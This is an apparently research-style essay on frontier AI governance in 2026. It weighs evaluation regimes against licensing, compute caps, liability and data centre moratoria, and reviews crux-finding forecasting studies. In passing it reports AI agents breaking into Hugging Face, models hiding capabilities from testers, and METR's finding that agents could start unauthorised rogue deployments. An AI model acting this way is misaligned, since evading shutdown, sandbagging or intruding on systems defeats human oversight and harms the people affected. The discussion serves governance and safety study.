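Stricter versions of the California and New York laws failed. SB 1047, the earlier California bill, would have required third-party audits and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, according to *SB 53 APCP analysis* (2025). It would also have created a state agency to oversee such models. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill. New York's legislature passed a similar ban in its first version of the RAISE Act, but the final law left it out.

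The European Union's code of practice goes further by putting an if-then commitment in a public rulebook. Under Measure 4.2, a developer that signs may go on developing, selling or using a model only if it has found the model's systemic risks acceptable. Otherwise it must reduce the risks before proceeding, and must restrict, withhold or withdraw the model where necessary. Under a companion measure, developers define tiers of risk by what their models can do. However, each company sets its own tiers and judges its own model. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined.

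### Licensing

A licensing law would require developers to get permission before releasing a model. It depends on evaluations more than any other alternative does, because the regulator has to decide on each model separately. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes an early attempt by Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat. Their bill would require government testing for any developer whose systems exceeded a compute threshold. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that the two were still pressing for a vote in September 2026.

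By early December, Congress had three more ambitious proposals. None is law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them:

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
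| Binding safety standards | None | Approval required before release | Models must meet government standards |
| Republican backer | None | None | One |

All three proposals would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. MONITOR is the full licensing regime, but SAFE might protect against more risks because its evaluators would test models before a company used them internally.

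Enforcement depends on having enough competent testers. In June 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* examined a blueprint for compulsory testing before release. It concluded that such a rule would be only as binding as the capacity of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that would run it, allows. If five companies each released a model every three months, CAISI would face 20 applications a year. METR spent about half a person-year on a single question about the speed of Anthropic's research. At that rate, answering ten such questions about each model would take about 100 staff. A government could easily afford to pay them, but it might struggle to find 100 people who know how to do the work.

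Licensing is less far-fetched than it was in 2024. Axios reported in May 2026 that the Trump administration, which had set out to free AI from government constraints, was preparing to become a gatekeeper for the most powerful models. The executive order that followed in June was weaker. It invited but did not require developers to give the government access 30 days before release (JURIST, *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*, 2026). Hashim and colleagues nevertheless think MONITOR would in effect formalise what the administration already does.

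Licensing also has commercial supporters. OpenAI asked for stricter rules than the June order contained. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* attributes this to both real safety concerns and business interests, since mandatory review would favour large companies and could shut cheap Chinese models out of the American market. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body, which would need good tests almost as much as a licensing agency would.

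### Compute limits

A compute cap forbids training runs above a set number of operations, whatever the resulting model can do. It needs no capability test, although legislators would probably look at past test results when choosing the number. Training also requires large numbers of specialised chips, which are easier to count than dangerous abilities are to measure.

SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act use compute thresholds to trigger extra duties, not to stop training. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The FRONTIER Act used the same figure when it was introduced in July, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post about the bill.

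Better algorithms weaken either kind of threshold. In Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that the company had trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. A cap at that level would not have stopped them, and a law based only on each model's training compute could have failed to cover them. The July version of FRONTIER partly avoided this problem by also tying its coverage to how much a company spends on AI research. Its sponsors defend this approach in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, published by Rep. Obernolte's office.

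*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need about 1.7 × 10²⁵ in a year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ in two. Legislators would have to divide the cap by six every year to keep the most capable legal model at the same level.

Even a fixed cap would slow progress, though. If developers would otherwise use four times as much training compute each year, and algorithms improved sixfold, effective compute would grow 24-fold a year, or about 4.6 doublings. With training compute frozen, it would grow sixfold, or about 2.6 doublings, so progress would slow by a little under half.

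The slowdown might be greater if the cap covered a company's total computing power, because researchers also need chips for the experiments that lead to better algorithms. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, including Barnett, drafted a treaty in 2025 that deals with the problem more directly by combining a cap on training with restrictions on research into better algorithms. Those restrictions would close the gap, but inspectors would find it much harder to monitor research than to count chips.

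The main obstacle to the alternatives is getting them enacted. None of the three bills in Congress contains a fixed cap, though SAFE would let CAISI require companies to limit their inputs.

### Liability

Liability law makes a developer pay for the harm its models cause. Habryka describes it as an immediate tax on AI development that would fall most heavily on the more capable systems of the future. His example, SB 1047, came close to becoming law. It passed the legislature, but the governor vetoed it. SAFE would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

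How much a liability regime relies on evaluations depends on the legal standard. Under a negligence rule, the injured party has to show that the developer took too little care. A test that revealed the danger would be strong evidence of that, so the developer has a reason not to run it. Under strict liability, the developer pays whether or not it was careless, so it gains nothing by avoiding the test.

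One case of the first kind is already in court. California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*). A win for the state would show that existing law can impose liability for some AI incidents.

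The Institute for Security and Technology believes liability for severe harms is what would give a developer's other duties consequences, but notes that the blueprint it reviewed states this only as a principle. Somebody would have to turn that principle into a standard courts could apply.

Liability works worst for the largest disasters, because a company can't pay more than it is worth. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion runs a 1% risk of causing $50 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $500 billion, but the company's expected loss is at most 1% of its value, or $10 billion, so it has only a fiftieth of the incentive it should have to prevent the damage. After an extinction, no one would be alive to sue. Liability seems to work well for break-ins and fraud, but not as a substitute for prevention when the harm could be unlimited.

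### Data center moratoria

Data center moratoria are the only structural measure that large numbers of voters have directly approved. On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures to restrict construction in various ways, by CNBC's count. They sided against data centers in nearly all of them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* reported that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota.

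These measures don't depend on evaluations, and a half-built data center is hard to hide. But the campaigns were about electricity bills, water and air pollution. Habryka thinks the environmental arguments are confused, but that the movement mostly reflects a reasonable general feeling that AI is frightening and bad. If he is wrong about the motive, a company could win over many of these voters by building its own power plant and cooling its chips without local water.

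The moratoria would have little effect on AI progress unless they spread. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months. If local bans blocked a tenth of that new capacity worldwide, they would delay its growth by about six weeks (9 × log₂(1/0.9) ≈ 1.4 months), roughly as long as Anthropic's voluntary delay in November. Blocking half would delay it by nine months. Local bans are unlikely to block even a tenth, since companies can build in other towns or abroad. A national moratorium would do more, but 41 local votes are weak evidence that Congress would pass one.

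### Bans on superintelligence and limits on pace

In September 2026, while half of Congress was out of town, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence (Irwin 2026, *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*). The public is more receptive. A poll before the midterms found that over half of US voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI (Mousicos 2026, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*).

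Even a ban on superintelligence would need some way to tell when a developer is getting too close. The government could test how capable models are, but it would then face the usual difficulties of testing. Or it could ban something easier to observe that leads towards superintelligence, such as very large training runs or research done by AI without people. ControlAI and its allies would probably prefer the second approach. It would forbid some harmless work, but a company could not evade it by having its model underperform on a test.

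SAFE contains a milder version of both approaches. It would let CAISI require companies to maintain set levels of human oversight and stay within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or in the inputs to development. Hashim and colleagues point out that CAISI could use this power to ban fully automated AI research. Limits on capability growth would need much better measurements than exist now. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had such a wide margin of error that a company accused of exceeding the limit could easily dispute a similar estimate. Limits on inputs and rules on human oversight would be easier to apply.

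The greater problem is that most of SAFE would take effect only after 18 months. If the length of task that models can handle keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will grow 32-fold in that time. The Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt models, so those powers might matter more than the rest of the bill.

### What Habryka and Karnofsky disagree about

Habryka and Karnofsky argued about these alternatives in the discussion of Karnofsky's post on Anthropic's rewritten policy. Habryka said that people worried about AI had split over strategy around 2023. Some, including him, wanted to persuade policymakers that progress was already too fast and should be slowed directly. Others thought it was too early for that and asked for conditional "if-then" commitments, which sceptics could accept. By Habryka's account, most of the field's resources went to the second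 plan, and it failed. He said that no country adopted such commitments and that the few companies that tried something similar regretted it. He thought there had been more appetite for direct regulation.

Karnofsky agreed that political will had fallen well short of his hopes, but he drew the opposite conclusion. He argued that if governments wouldn't commit to slowing down later, once there was evidence of danger, they were even less likely to slow down now. He had seen almost no interest in limiting the size of training runs, and the compute thresholds he knew of only triggered reporting.

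He also thought a global pause in 2023 would have been worse than a pause at the point Anthropic's original policy implied, because the earlier pause would have kept researchers from studying more capable models and prevented almost no catastrophic risk.

Habryka answered that he had never thought a sudden pause in 2023 was feasible. He used "direct regulation" to mean measures that could slow progress gradually, such as liability, data center moratoria, taxes on AI chips and extensive auditing. He would judge each by how much it slowed the growth of capabilities and how much easier it made further slowing. He was more doubtful about licensing, which he guessed would backfire. He also said that support for slowing AI had roughly matched or slightly exceeded his low expectations from 2023.

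By then the two were partly talking about different things. Habryka said the proposals making some progress did not look much like responsible scaling policies. Karnofsky objected that Habryka was comparing a narrow policy, if-then commitments, with a broad family of measures, almost any of which could count as a success. He suggested comparing policies of similar breadth. Policies that explicitly aimed to slow AI had made no progress, he said, while SB 53 and the EU code both contained elements of companies' safety frameworks. Among broader approaches, testing models, reducing the dangers and reporting on both had also made more progress than direct regulation.

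Neither of them mentioned Mythos Preview or anything later, so the rest of 2026 is a fairly independent test of their views.

Karnofsky has the stronger case on what has become law. California, New York, Illinois and the EU all adopted some form of safety framework, and none adopted a policy designed to slow AI. Measure 4.2 also counts against Habryka's claim that nobody has worked out how to connect capability evaluations to policy. All three bills in Congress would set up an evaluation regime. So would the accord that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed with President Trump in September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The six companies have since agreed to hire outside safety auditors by December 31, according to *White House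 says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

The ballot results support Habryka's position, since voters approved a measure on his list almost everywhere they were asked. SAFE, which includes liability and limits on pace and won a Republican backer, supports it too. The American state laws also don't specify what a developer must do when a model reaches a given capability, so they keep the paperwork of if-then commitments without requiring the response.

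Some events support both positions. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, they asked the government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately pace automated AI development. Habryka's goal is to slow AI down, but building the tools first is closer to Karnofsky's method. A bill responding to the statement would direct CAISI to track how far AI systems can improve themselves, which is again a job for evaluators.

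### Whether evaluation work crowds out advocacy

Habryka also holds that the 2023 choice used up people and money that could have gone into direct regulation. He calls it the decision that most affected where AI safety talent went, and estimates that about 60% of the field's talent and funding moved to such plans. METR and Apollo Research became some of the most prestigious places to work. Alfour makes a similar complaint and wants no further investment in evaluation.

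The claim depends on two assumptions: that evaluators would otherwise have worked on regulation, and that their work would have achieved something.

Others in the discussion challenged the first assumption. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, said that only two or three of its employees had been working full time on technical AI safety before they joined. Another participant named more than a dozen who had been involved with the field for years, but Barnes replied that most of those had been students, grantmakers or part-time researchers. Habryka said he cared less about technical researchers because he thought additional generalists, entrepreneurs and communicators were much more valuable. That version of the argument is sensible, but it makes the losses smaller, since someone hired to build software tests may not be good at persuading politicians. Habryka also withdrew a claim that most safety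 work at Anthropic was oriented around its policy, and lowered his estimate to perhaps 15% to 20%.

The loss of attention may matter more than the loss of staff. Alfour notes that evaluation organisations rarely mention extinction. When he searched their websites for the word, he found no results for AISI, one for Apollo and two for METR. He thinks outsiders take this silence as confirmation that nothing is urgent. Word counts are a crude measure, since evaluators often write "catastrophic risk" instead, but a lawmaker who hears only about benchmark scores may well not realise that extinction is a concern. Habryka says that almost every policymaker he has seen engage seriously with the subject concludes that preventing superintelligence is paramount. If that is typical, talking mainly about tests for three years wasted many chances to persuade policymakers.

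Defenders answer that laws need tools to put them into practice. One commenter on Alfour's post described a chicken-and-egg problem, in which legislators struggle to pass a rule when nobody has worked out how to implement it. They could create a powerful agency to settle the details, but that takes more political will and may produce a slow bureaucracy that achieves little.

The bills of late 2026 support this reply, since FRONTIER and MONITOR both rely on independent verification organisations, which need staff. But the tools are less ready than this reply implies. The Institute for Security and Technology described the blueprint it reviewed as assuming a private assessor industry "stood up from scratch", and suggested that government testing might be faster and more independent. Legislators may also have chosen evaluation regimes partly because the experts around them knew how to do evaluation,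 which would be a kind of crowding out that counting job moves could not detect.

Alfour's objection to Apollo's plan has weakened. Apollo's account of how its work would help assumed that regulations would require outside audits and action after worrying results. Alfour pointed out that no such regulations existed. One of his readers replied that the EU code now calls for outside evaluation, so the first assumption is starting to come true. The second assumption is still mostly unmet, although Measure 4.2 of the code is an exception.

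Evaluation probably drew some talent and a good deal of attention away from direct advocacy, but there is little sign that it prevented laws that would otherwise have passed. Voters in 41 local contests were persuaded without help from METR's staff, which also shows that people outside the AI safety field could create political will for structural measures while the field was working on something else.

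### Where political will comes from

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its implied promise to pause and gave the political climate as one reason. That climate began to change less than two months later, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a remarkable shift after the announcement, most visibly among Trump administration officials who had spent months dismissing national security concerns about AI. Incidents had a similar effect. A House bill to let the government shut down risky models appeared in July, soon after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*).

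Defenders of evaluation can fairly say that tests demonstrating a dangerous capability led a hostile government to act, as they had hoped in 2023. But no official had promised to act when AI reached that level of hacking ability, so the response was improvised and left plenty of room for lobbying. *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, recounts several days in June when observers believed that David Sacks, Elon Musk and others had talked Trump out of the executive order.

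Trump's own statements shifted repeatedly that autumn. On September 14 he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. Within three weeks he had signed the accord with the six companies and announced a task force, described in CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). In early November he told Reuters, "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave America far behind China. On November 19, Bloomberg reported, he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". Together, these suggest that he might accept a narrow law and veto a strong one, but nobody could have predicted the September accord from his hoax remark.

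Public opinion has been steadier. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a late September poll of 2,140 adults, in which 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. Among Democrats, 76% thought it was too quick, compared with 54% of Republicans. The Republican majority may not be real, because the margin of error for one party's supporters is wider than the overall 2.9 points. Another September poll, reported in *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026), found that half of voters thought AI was moving too fast.

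Large majorities in both parties told Labow's pollsters that keeping AI under human control should be a priority. The parties differed much more over minimising environmental harm, which is the usual argument against data centers. Advocates who want a bipartisan coalition might therefore do better to emphasise human control than water use. But 39% of adults trusted neither party to handle AI well, and similar shares of both parties also wanted the government to promote innovation. People who think AI is moving too fast can also still vote based on other issues, such as grocery prices.

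Congress has been slow to turn this opinion into law. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Legislators' willingness to propose new rules has changed faster. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, explains that the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from June, would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years. Bullock considered it the best federal framework yet proposed, but harmful overall because of that clause. None of the three December proposals would override stronger state laws. The stronger FRONTIER Act has lost the formal backing of Jay Obernolte, the Republican who led the original, so it may have become more useful but less likely to pass.

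AI companies help create the political will they describe. In September, Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, wrote that he was glad the biggest AI companies were "clamoring for regulation", and named their idea of placing independent monitors inside the companies as one of the most promising. In October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft was much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act and might have made it legally harder to stop a dangerous release. The leaked draft may not have been Anthropic's final position, and Amodei called for much stronger measures in November. Still, a company that offers Congress a weak bill is partly responsible for weak political will.

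The companies face one obstacle they didn't create, which is antitrust law. On September 18 a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. According to the Associated Press, Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

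The suit may fail, but it makes any joint promise to pause riskier, including one that depends on test results. Companies that obey a legal limit are not conspiring, so developers who really want to slow down together have a practical reason to ask for a law.

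## What evidence would change each side's mind

Someone can find each premise of the case for evaluation-centered governance fairly plausible and still reject the conclusion, because the premises have to hold together. Suppose a person thinks that dangerous capabilities would give timely warning in 80% of cases. Given a warning, testers would interpret it correctly 70% of the time. Given a correct reading, they would report it honestly 70% of the time, and given an honest report, somebody would act on it half the time. The chance that testing prevents the harm is then

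**0.8 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.5 ≈ 0.20**

None of these estimates is especially pessimistic, but together they imply that testing prevents about one disaster in five. Testing would have to prevent nine in ten to achieve the tenfold cut in risk that Christiano hopes for.

If a structural measure, such as a compute cap, would work 60% of the time once enacted, it needs more than about a one-in-three chance of enactment to beat testing (0.196 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 0.33). This break-even point changes if any of the four estimates changes.

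### Which disagreement decides the policy

The next table changes one estimate at a time. The low values are guesses at what a convinced critic might say, and 0.95 represents a confident defender's estimate.

| Estimate | Starting value | Critic's value | Break-even at critic's value | Break-even at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning in time | 0.8 | 0.4 | 16% | 39% |
| Correct reading | 0.7 | 0.2 | 9% | 44% |
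| Honest report | 0.7 | 0.4 | 19% | 44% |
| Action | 0.5 | 0.1 | 7% | 62% |

Someone who gives the structural measure a 5% chance of enactment should prefer testing in every row. Evidence that tests are unreliable or that companies are dishonest won't change which policy this person supports, though evidence about politics might. Karnofsky, who had seen almost no appetite for slowing AI, may be close to this position.

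Someone who gives the structural measure a 50% chance of enactment should prefer it to testing unless developers nearly always act on bad results, so only evidence about what developers do could persuade this person to favour testing. Someone who puts the chance at 12% starts out in favour of testing and would switch if convinced either that testers usually misread the evidence or that developers usually ignore it. At 30%, accepting any one of the critic's four values would be enough to make the person switch.

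A critic and a defender can argue about whether evaluators are independent even when the answer wouldn't change which policy either one supports. They would do better to start by comparing their estimates of what a legislature will pass.

### What the multiplication leaves out

Each estimate has to be conditional on the ones before it. Suppose one developer reports 95% of bad results honestly and acts on 90% of those reports, while another reports 45% honestly and acts on 10% of those reports. On average they report 70% and act on 50%, the figures used above, and multiplying those averages gives 35%. But the average share of bad results that are both reported honestly and acted on is 45%, because the developer that reports more honestly also acts on more of its reports. Using 45% instead of 35% raises the chance that testing works to 25% and the break-even point to 42%.

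That correction helps the defenders, but the same example weakens their case if the careless developer alone could cause the catastrophe. The average is then irrelevant, and testing that developer's models would prevent the harm less than 3% of the time.

A government could adopt both testing and structural measures, though the comparison treats them as rivals. They compete only if one makes the other less likely. Suppose a structural measure has a 40% chance of enactment without any testing regime, so that it prevents 24% of disasters on average. If testing works 20% of the time, independently of the measure, then adding it does harm only if it cuts the measure's chance of enactment to below 9%. If testing works just 4% of the time, a drop to just below 35% is enough. Alfour's complaint that evaluators make everyone complacent should therefore worry people much more if they believe that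 developers ignore bad results.

Finally, one set of numbers can't describe every threat. A person might reasonably give "correct reading" a probability of 0.8 for hacking and 0.2 for a model that deceives its testers, and so want different policies for the two.

### Asking for beliefs conditional on an outcome

People often say that some event would change their minds. To check, one can ask how confident they are now, how likely they think the event is, and how confident they would be if it happened. Those answers fix how confident they must be if it doesn't happen, because

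**belief now = chance of event × belief if it happens + chance of no event × belief if it doesn't**

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with an imaginary forecaster, Alice. She sees a 20% chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will behave in ways that let it copy itself and avoid shutdown. If she would raise her 20% to 28% on seeing that behavior, she must lower it to 15.7% if the behavior hasn't appeared by 2030. Staying at 20% in that case would be inconsistent with her other estimates.

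The same check works for beliefs about governance. Suppose a defender is 70% confident that test results change costly decisions, and thinks there is a 40% chance that by the end of 2027 some company will delay a major release and name a test result as the reason. If such a delay would raise the defender's confidence to 85%, its absence has to lower it to 60%. A defender who would become more confident after a delay but no less confident without one is being inconsistent. If the defender would stay at 70% either way, the delay is not a crux.

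A person's beliefs may change a lot without changing which policy they prefer. In the first example, the person who gave a structural measure a 5% chance of passing could lose nearly all trust in developers and still prefer testing.

A crux in this sense also has to be reasonably likely. Rosenberg and colleagues use "red flag" for an event that would greatly change someone's forecast, whether or not they expect it to happen. In their study, two separate events in which AI killed large and growing numbers of people would raise the median sceptic's forecast from about 0.1% to 1.3%. But that sceptic gave this a 0.25% chance of happening by 2030, so waiting for it is a poor way to settle the disagreement.

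### Twenty-two people who tried to find their cruxes

Rosenberg and colleagues, most of them at the Forecasting Research Institute, ran the most careful attempt to find cruxes about AI risk. In April and May 2023 they brought together 11 people who were sceptical that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 who were concerned that it would. Nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with a proven forecasting record, and two were domain experts. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project.

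An existential catastrophe meant extinction, or a collapse so deep that humanity stayed tiny or destitute for a million years. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They read background material, argued on a forum, and met in pairs on video calls where each had to summarise the other's view. The project produced about 250 ideas for cruxes. Participants then made ten-minute forecasts on 33 of them and spent about an hour each on four questions.

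The sceptics and the concerned participants barely converged. The median sceptic's estimate went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's went from 25% to 20%. Each side could state the other's best arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the reason. Such stubbornness isn't unique to AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had worked with their opponents. About 34% reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% said they hadn't, and 41% gave a more complicated answer.

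Five of the questions are about evaluation or what counts as evidence. Each cell gives the sceptics' median first, then the concerned group's.

| By 2030 | Chance of this | Risk of catastrophe if yes | Risk if no |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that leading models can replicate, gain resources and evade shutdown | 1% / 25% | 1% / 25% | 0.10% / 22.8% |
| The US government requires testing before deployment | 10% / 80% | 0.10% / 21% | 0.10% / 21% |
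| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their own estimates | 3% / 20% | 0.10% / 6% | 0.10% / 32.4% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 5% / 30% | 1% / 28% | 0.02% / 16.7% |
| AI solves novel mathematical problems | 20% / 10% | 0.12% / 20% | 0.10% / 23.8% |

(Each figure is a separate median, so the rows need not satisfy the formula above.)

The outside evaluator's finding, counting both versions of the question, was the crux in the study expected to reduce disagreement most for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant. The runner-up came first for seven pairs. Sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments but said they would respond to a demonstration, and the median sceptic's estimate would rise tenfold.

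Even the best crux would narrow the median pair's 22.7-percentage-point gap by only about 1.2 points, or 5%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* gives a reason to expect such a small effect, which is that if one likely event could bring two people together, they would already disagree less. Participants also did not forecast how their views would change if several events happened together, and a run of surprises could move them further than any single one.

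Moreover, most of the expected agreement would come from evaluators finding nothing, which would make the concerned group slightly less worried. Barnett and Thiergart trust this kind of result least. If the tests were poor, or the models hid their capabilities, the two groups would agree more by 2030 without either having learned much.

The concerned participants also disagreed about what a positive finding would mean. One raised their estimate by ten points to account for shorter timelines. Another would be "a bit less worried", because evaluators good enough to reveal such behaviour would be doing their job. A third couldn't tell how the two effects would balance. This disagreement may be why the group's median stayed at 25%.

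A testing requirement changed neither group's median, but this doesn't necessarily count against evaluation-centered governance. Participants had ten minutes for that question, and most seem to have considered everything the event would tell them about the world. A testing law might make AI safer, but its passage might also mean that something alarming had happened first, and the two effects could have cancelled out.

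Impressive capabilities alone seem unlikely to end the argument. The sceptics forecast that they would hardly react if AI solved novel mathematical problems, and the concerned group forecast that they would become slightly *less* worried.

The study was about catastrophe rather than policy, so its results only partly apply here. One sceptic thought governments should respond the same way to a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity as to a 25% chance, so the disagreement the project set out to explain was not a crux for that person's views on policy.

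### What has happened to those forecasts

No evaluator is known to have reported all three abilities in METR's question. The closest finding so far is METR's own. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), AI agents working inside leading companies early in the year plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one going against a determined effort to shut it down.

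METR's result falls short of the full finding because it does not meet the condition on evading shutdown. But the median sceptic in 2023 gave the full finding only a 1% chance by the end of 2030, and METR found part of it more than four years before that deadline. Sceptics who agreed with that median should now think the full finding much more likely, even if their estimate of the risk of catastrophe hardly changes until the full finding is made. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially harder to stop within months, and tentatively planned a similar study for late 2026.

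Neither camp's near-term forecasts have earned it much extra trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* follows up the larger 2022 tournament that the sceptics came from. On 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025, superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate, and both underestimated AI progress.

### Who has changed their mind, and why

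One of the most informative questions for each group was whether people like them would change their minds. Seeing people who defended evaluation-centered governance in 2023 change their minds may therefore persuade other defenders more than another argument from a critic would.

Karnofsky gave up the idea of a single risk line after test results came back ambiguous and political will fell short. In the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he also wrote that some of the project's founding hopes now looked untenable, though he didn't consider the matter settled. But he says he always expected the policies to work through government action and to change dramatically. His original goals included a "forcing function", a deadline that would make companies work urgently on protections, and he says this did not need ironclad promises. Proof that companies won't keep a promise to pause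 would therefore move him less than it would move someone who had counted on that promise.

He has given some idea of what would change his mind. He wrote that "the situation might be different" if there were strong and broad political will to treat AI like nuclear power.

Hubinger had said that the route through regulation depended on the policies turning into law, and he lost faith in it when he judged that this condition had failed. This is how a crux should work, and by the same reasoning he should change his mind again if the laws arrive. The European code of practice and the bills now before Congress are at least a reason to ask him again.

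The participant who told Habryka that his view of the policies had "aged better" promised to write about how they had been wrong and why. They limited the concession to what the two had said in an earlier post. Until the explanation appears, it isn't clear which evidence changed the participant's mind, so the remark supports Habryka's past predictions more than his present strategy.

*Have we already lost?* (2026) reassesses the plan of 2024 more fully. Its author had understood that plan as having three stages: buy time through conditional commitments, use moderately powerful AI to do research in that time, and turn the research into technical and political solutions. Evaluations belonged to the first stage, where they were meant to build political will and make the commitments possible. The author now thinks that many of the governance plans failed in ways that reflect poorly on their own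 "naivete in 2024", and that the AI safety community gave up its independence by committing itself fully to Anthropic. The author still answers no to the title's question. One reader objected that the three-stage plan had belonged to the people around Constellation, the centre where METR works, and not to the whole field.

Politics and company behaviour did more to change these minds than any discovery about how suddenly capabilities arrive. This fits the break-even table, where the estimate for action has the widest effect. Most of the changes were away from the hopes of 2023. This supports the critics, though perhaps less than it seems to, because the defenders had made more specific predictions and so had more chances to be wrong.

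Some of the adversarial collaboration's participants may have changed their minds too early. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts in spring 2023, three credited the unexpectedly serious response from governments and the public. One went from 60% to 30%, partly because a slowdown seemed more likely. If Karnofsky is right that political will later fell well short, part of that drop should have been reversed by early 2026, before opinion in Washington began to shift again.

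Someone who loses faith in if-then commitments can still support evaluation. A member of METR, writing in the same discussion as Karnofsky, described METR's purpose as keeping the world from being taken by surprise, giving independent advice, and finding problems that companies had missed. METR can pursue these aims even if companies have made no promises. Evidence that the promises failed should change expectations of how much METR's findings can achieve, but METR could accept that evidence and continue its work.

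### Tests that could move each side

A few people and organisations have said what would change their minds. GovAI, which researches AI governance, would rather a company be honest about its constraints than make commitments it won't follow in practice. But its verdict on the rewritten policy, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, depends on how Anthropic carries the policy out and how other companies react. GovAI hopes they will copy the Risk Reports and Roadmaps, and fears they will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Eleven other companies have frameworks of their own.

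Statements this clear are rare, so some tests in the table are marked "inferred". These follow from a side's argument, but the people named have not accepted them as tests.

| Disagreement | What would be seen, and where | Whom it should move | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| How suddenly capabilities arrive | METR's repeat study finds rogue deployments getting harder to stop by degrees, or going from fragile to robust in one step | By degrees: critics who doubt there are useful precursors. In one step: defenders who rely on a safety buffer | Inferred |
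| Whether tests can become reliable | One team trains some models to hide a dangerous skill, and outside testers try to pick them out | 90% found: Barnett and Thiergart. Many missed: anyone who relies on a clean result | Inferred |
| Whether tests can become reliable | Quick biology tests predict the result of the next laboratory trial, or fail to | Success: critics of biological testing. Failure: defenders who expect the science to mature | Inferred |
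| How far developers can be trusted | An evaluator publishes that a valuable model's risk is not low, and keeps or loses its access | Keeps it: Gyges. Loses it: defenders of voluntary access | Inferred |
| How far developers can be trusted | Evaluators inside companies repeatedly report that public statements left out important doubts | People who accept companies' own reports | Inferred |
| Whether results force costly decisions | A company holds back a profitable model, names a test result as the reason, and loses ground to rivals | Habryka and others who call if-then commitments dead | Inferred |
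| Whether results force costly decisions | Other developers adopt Risk Reports, or weaken their frameworks and cite Anthropic | GovAI | Stated |
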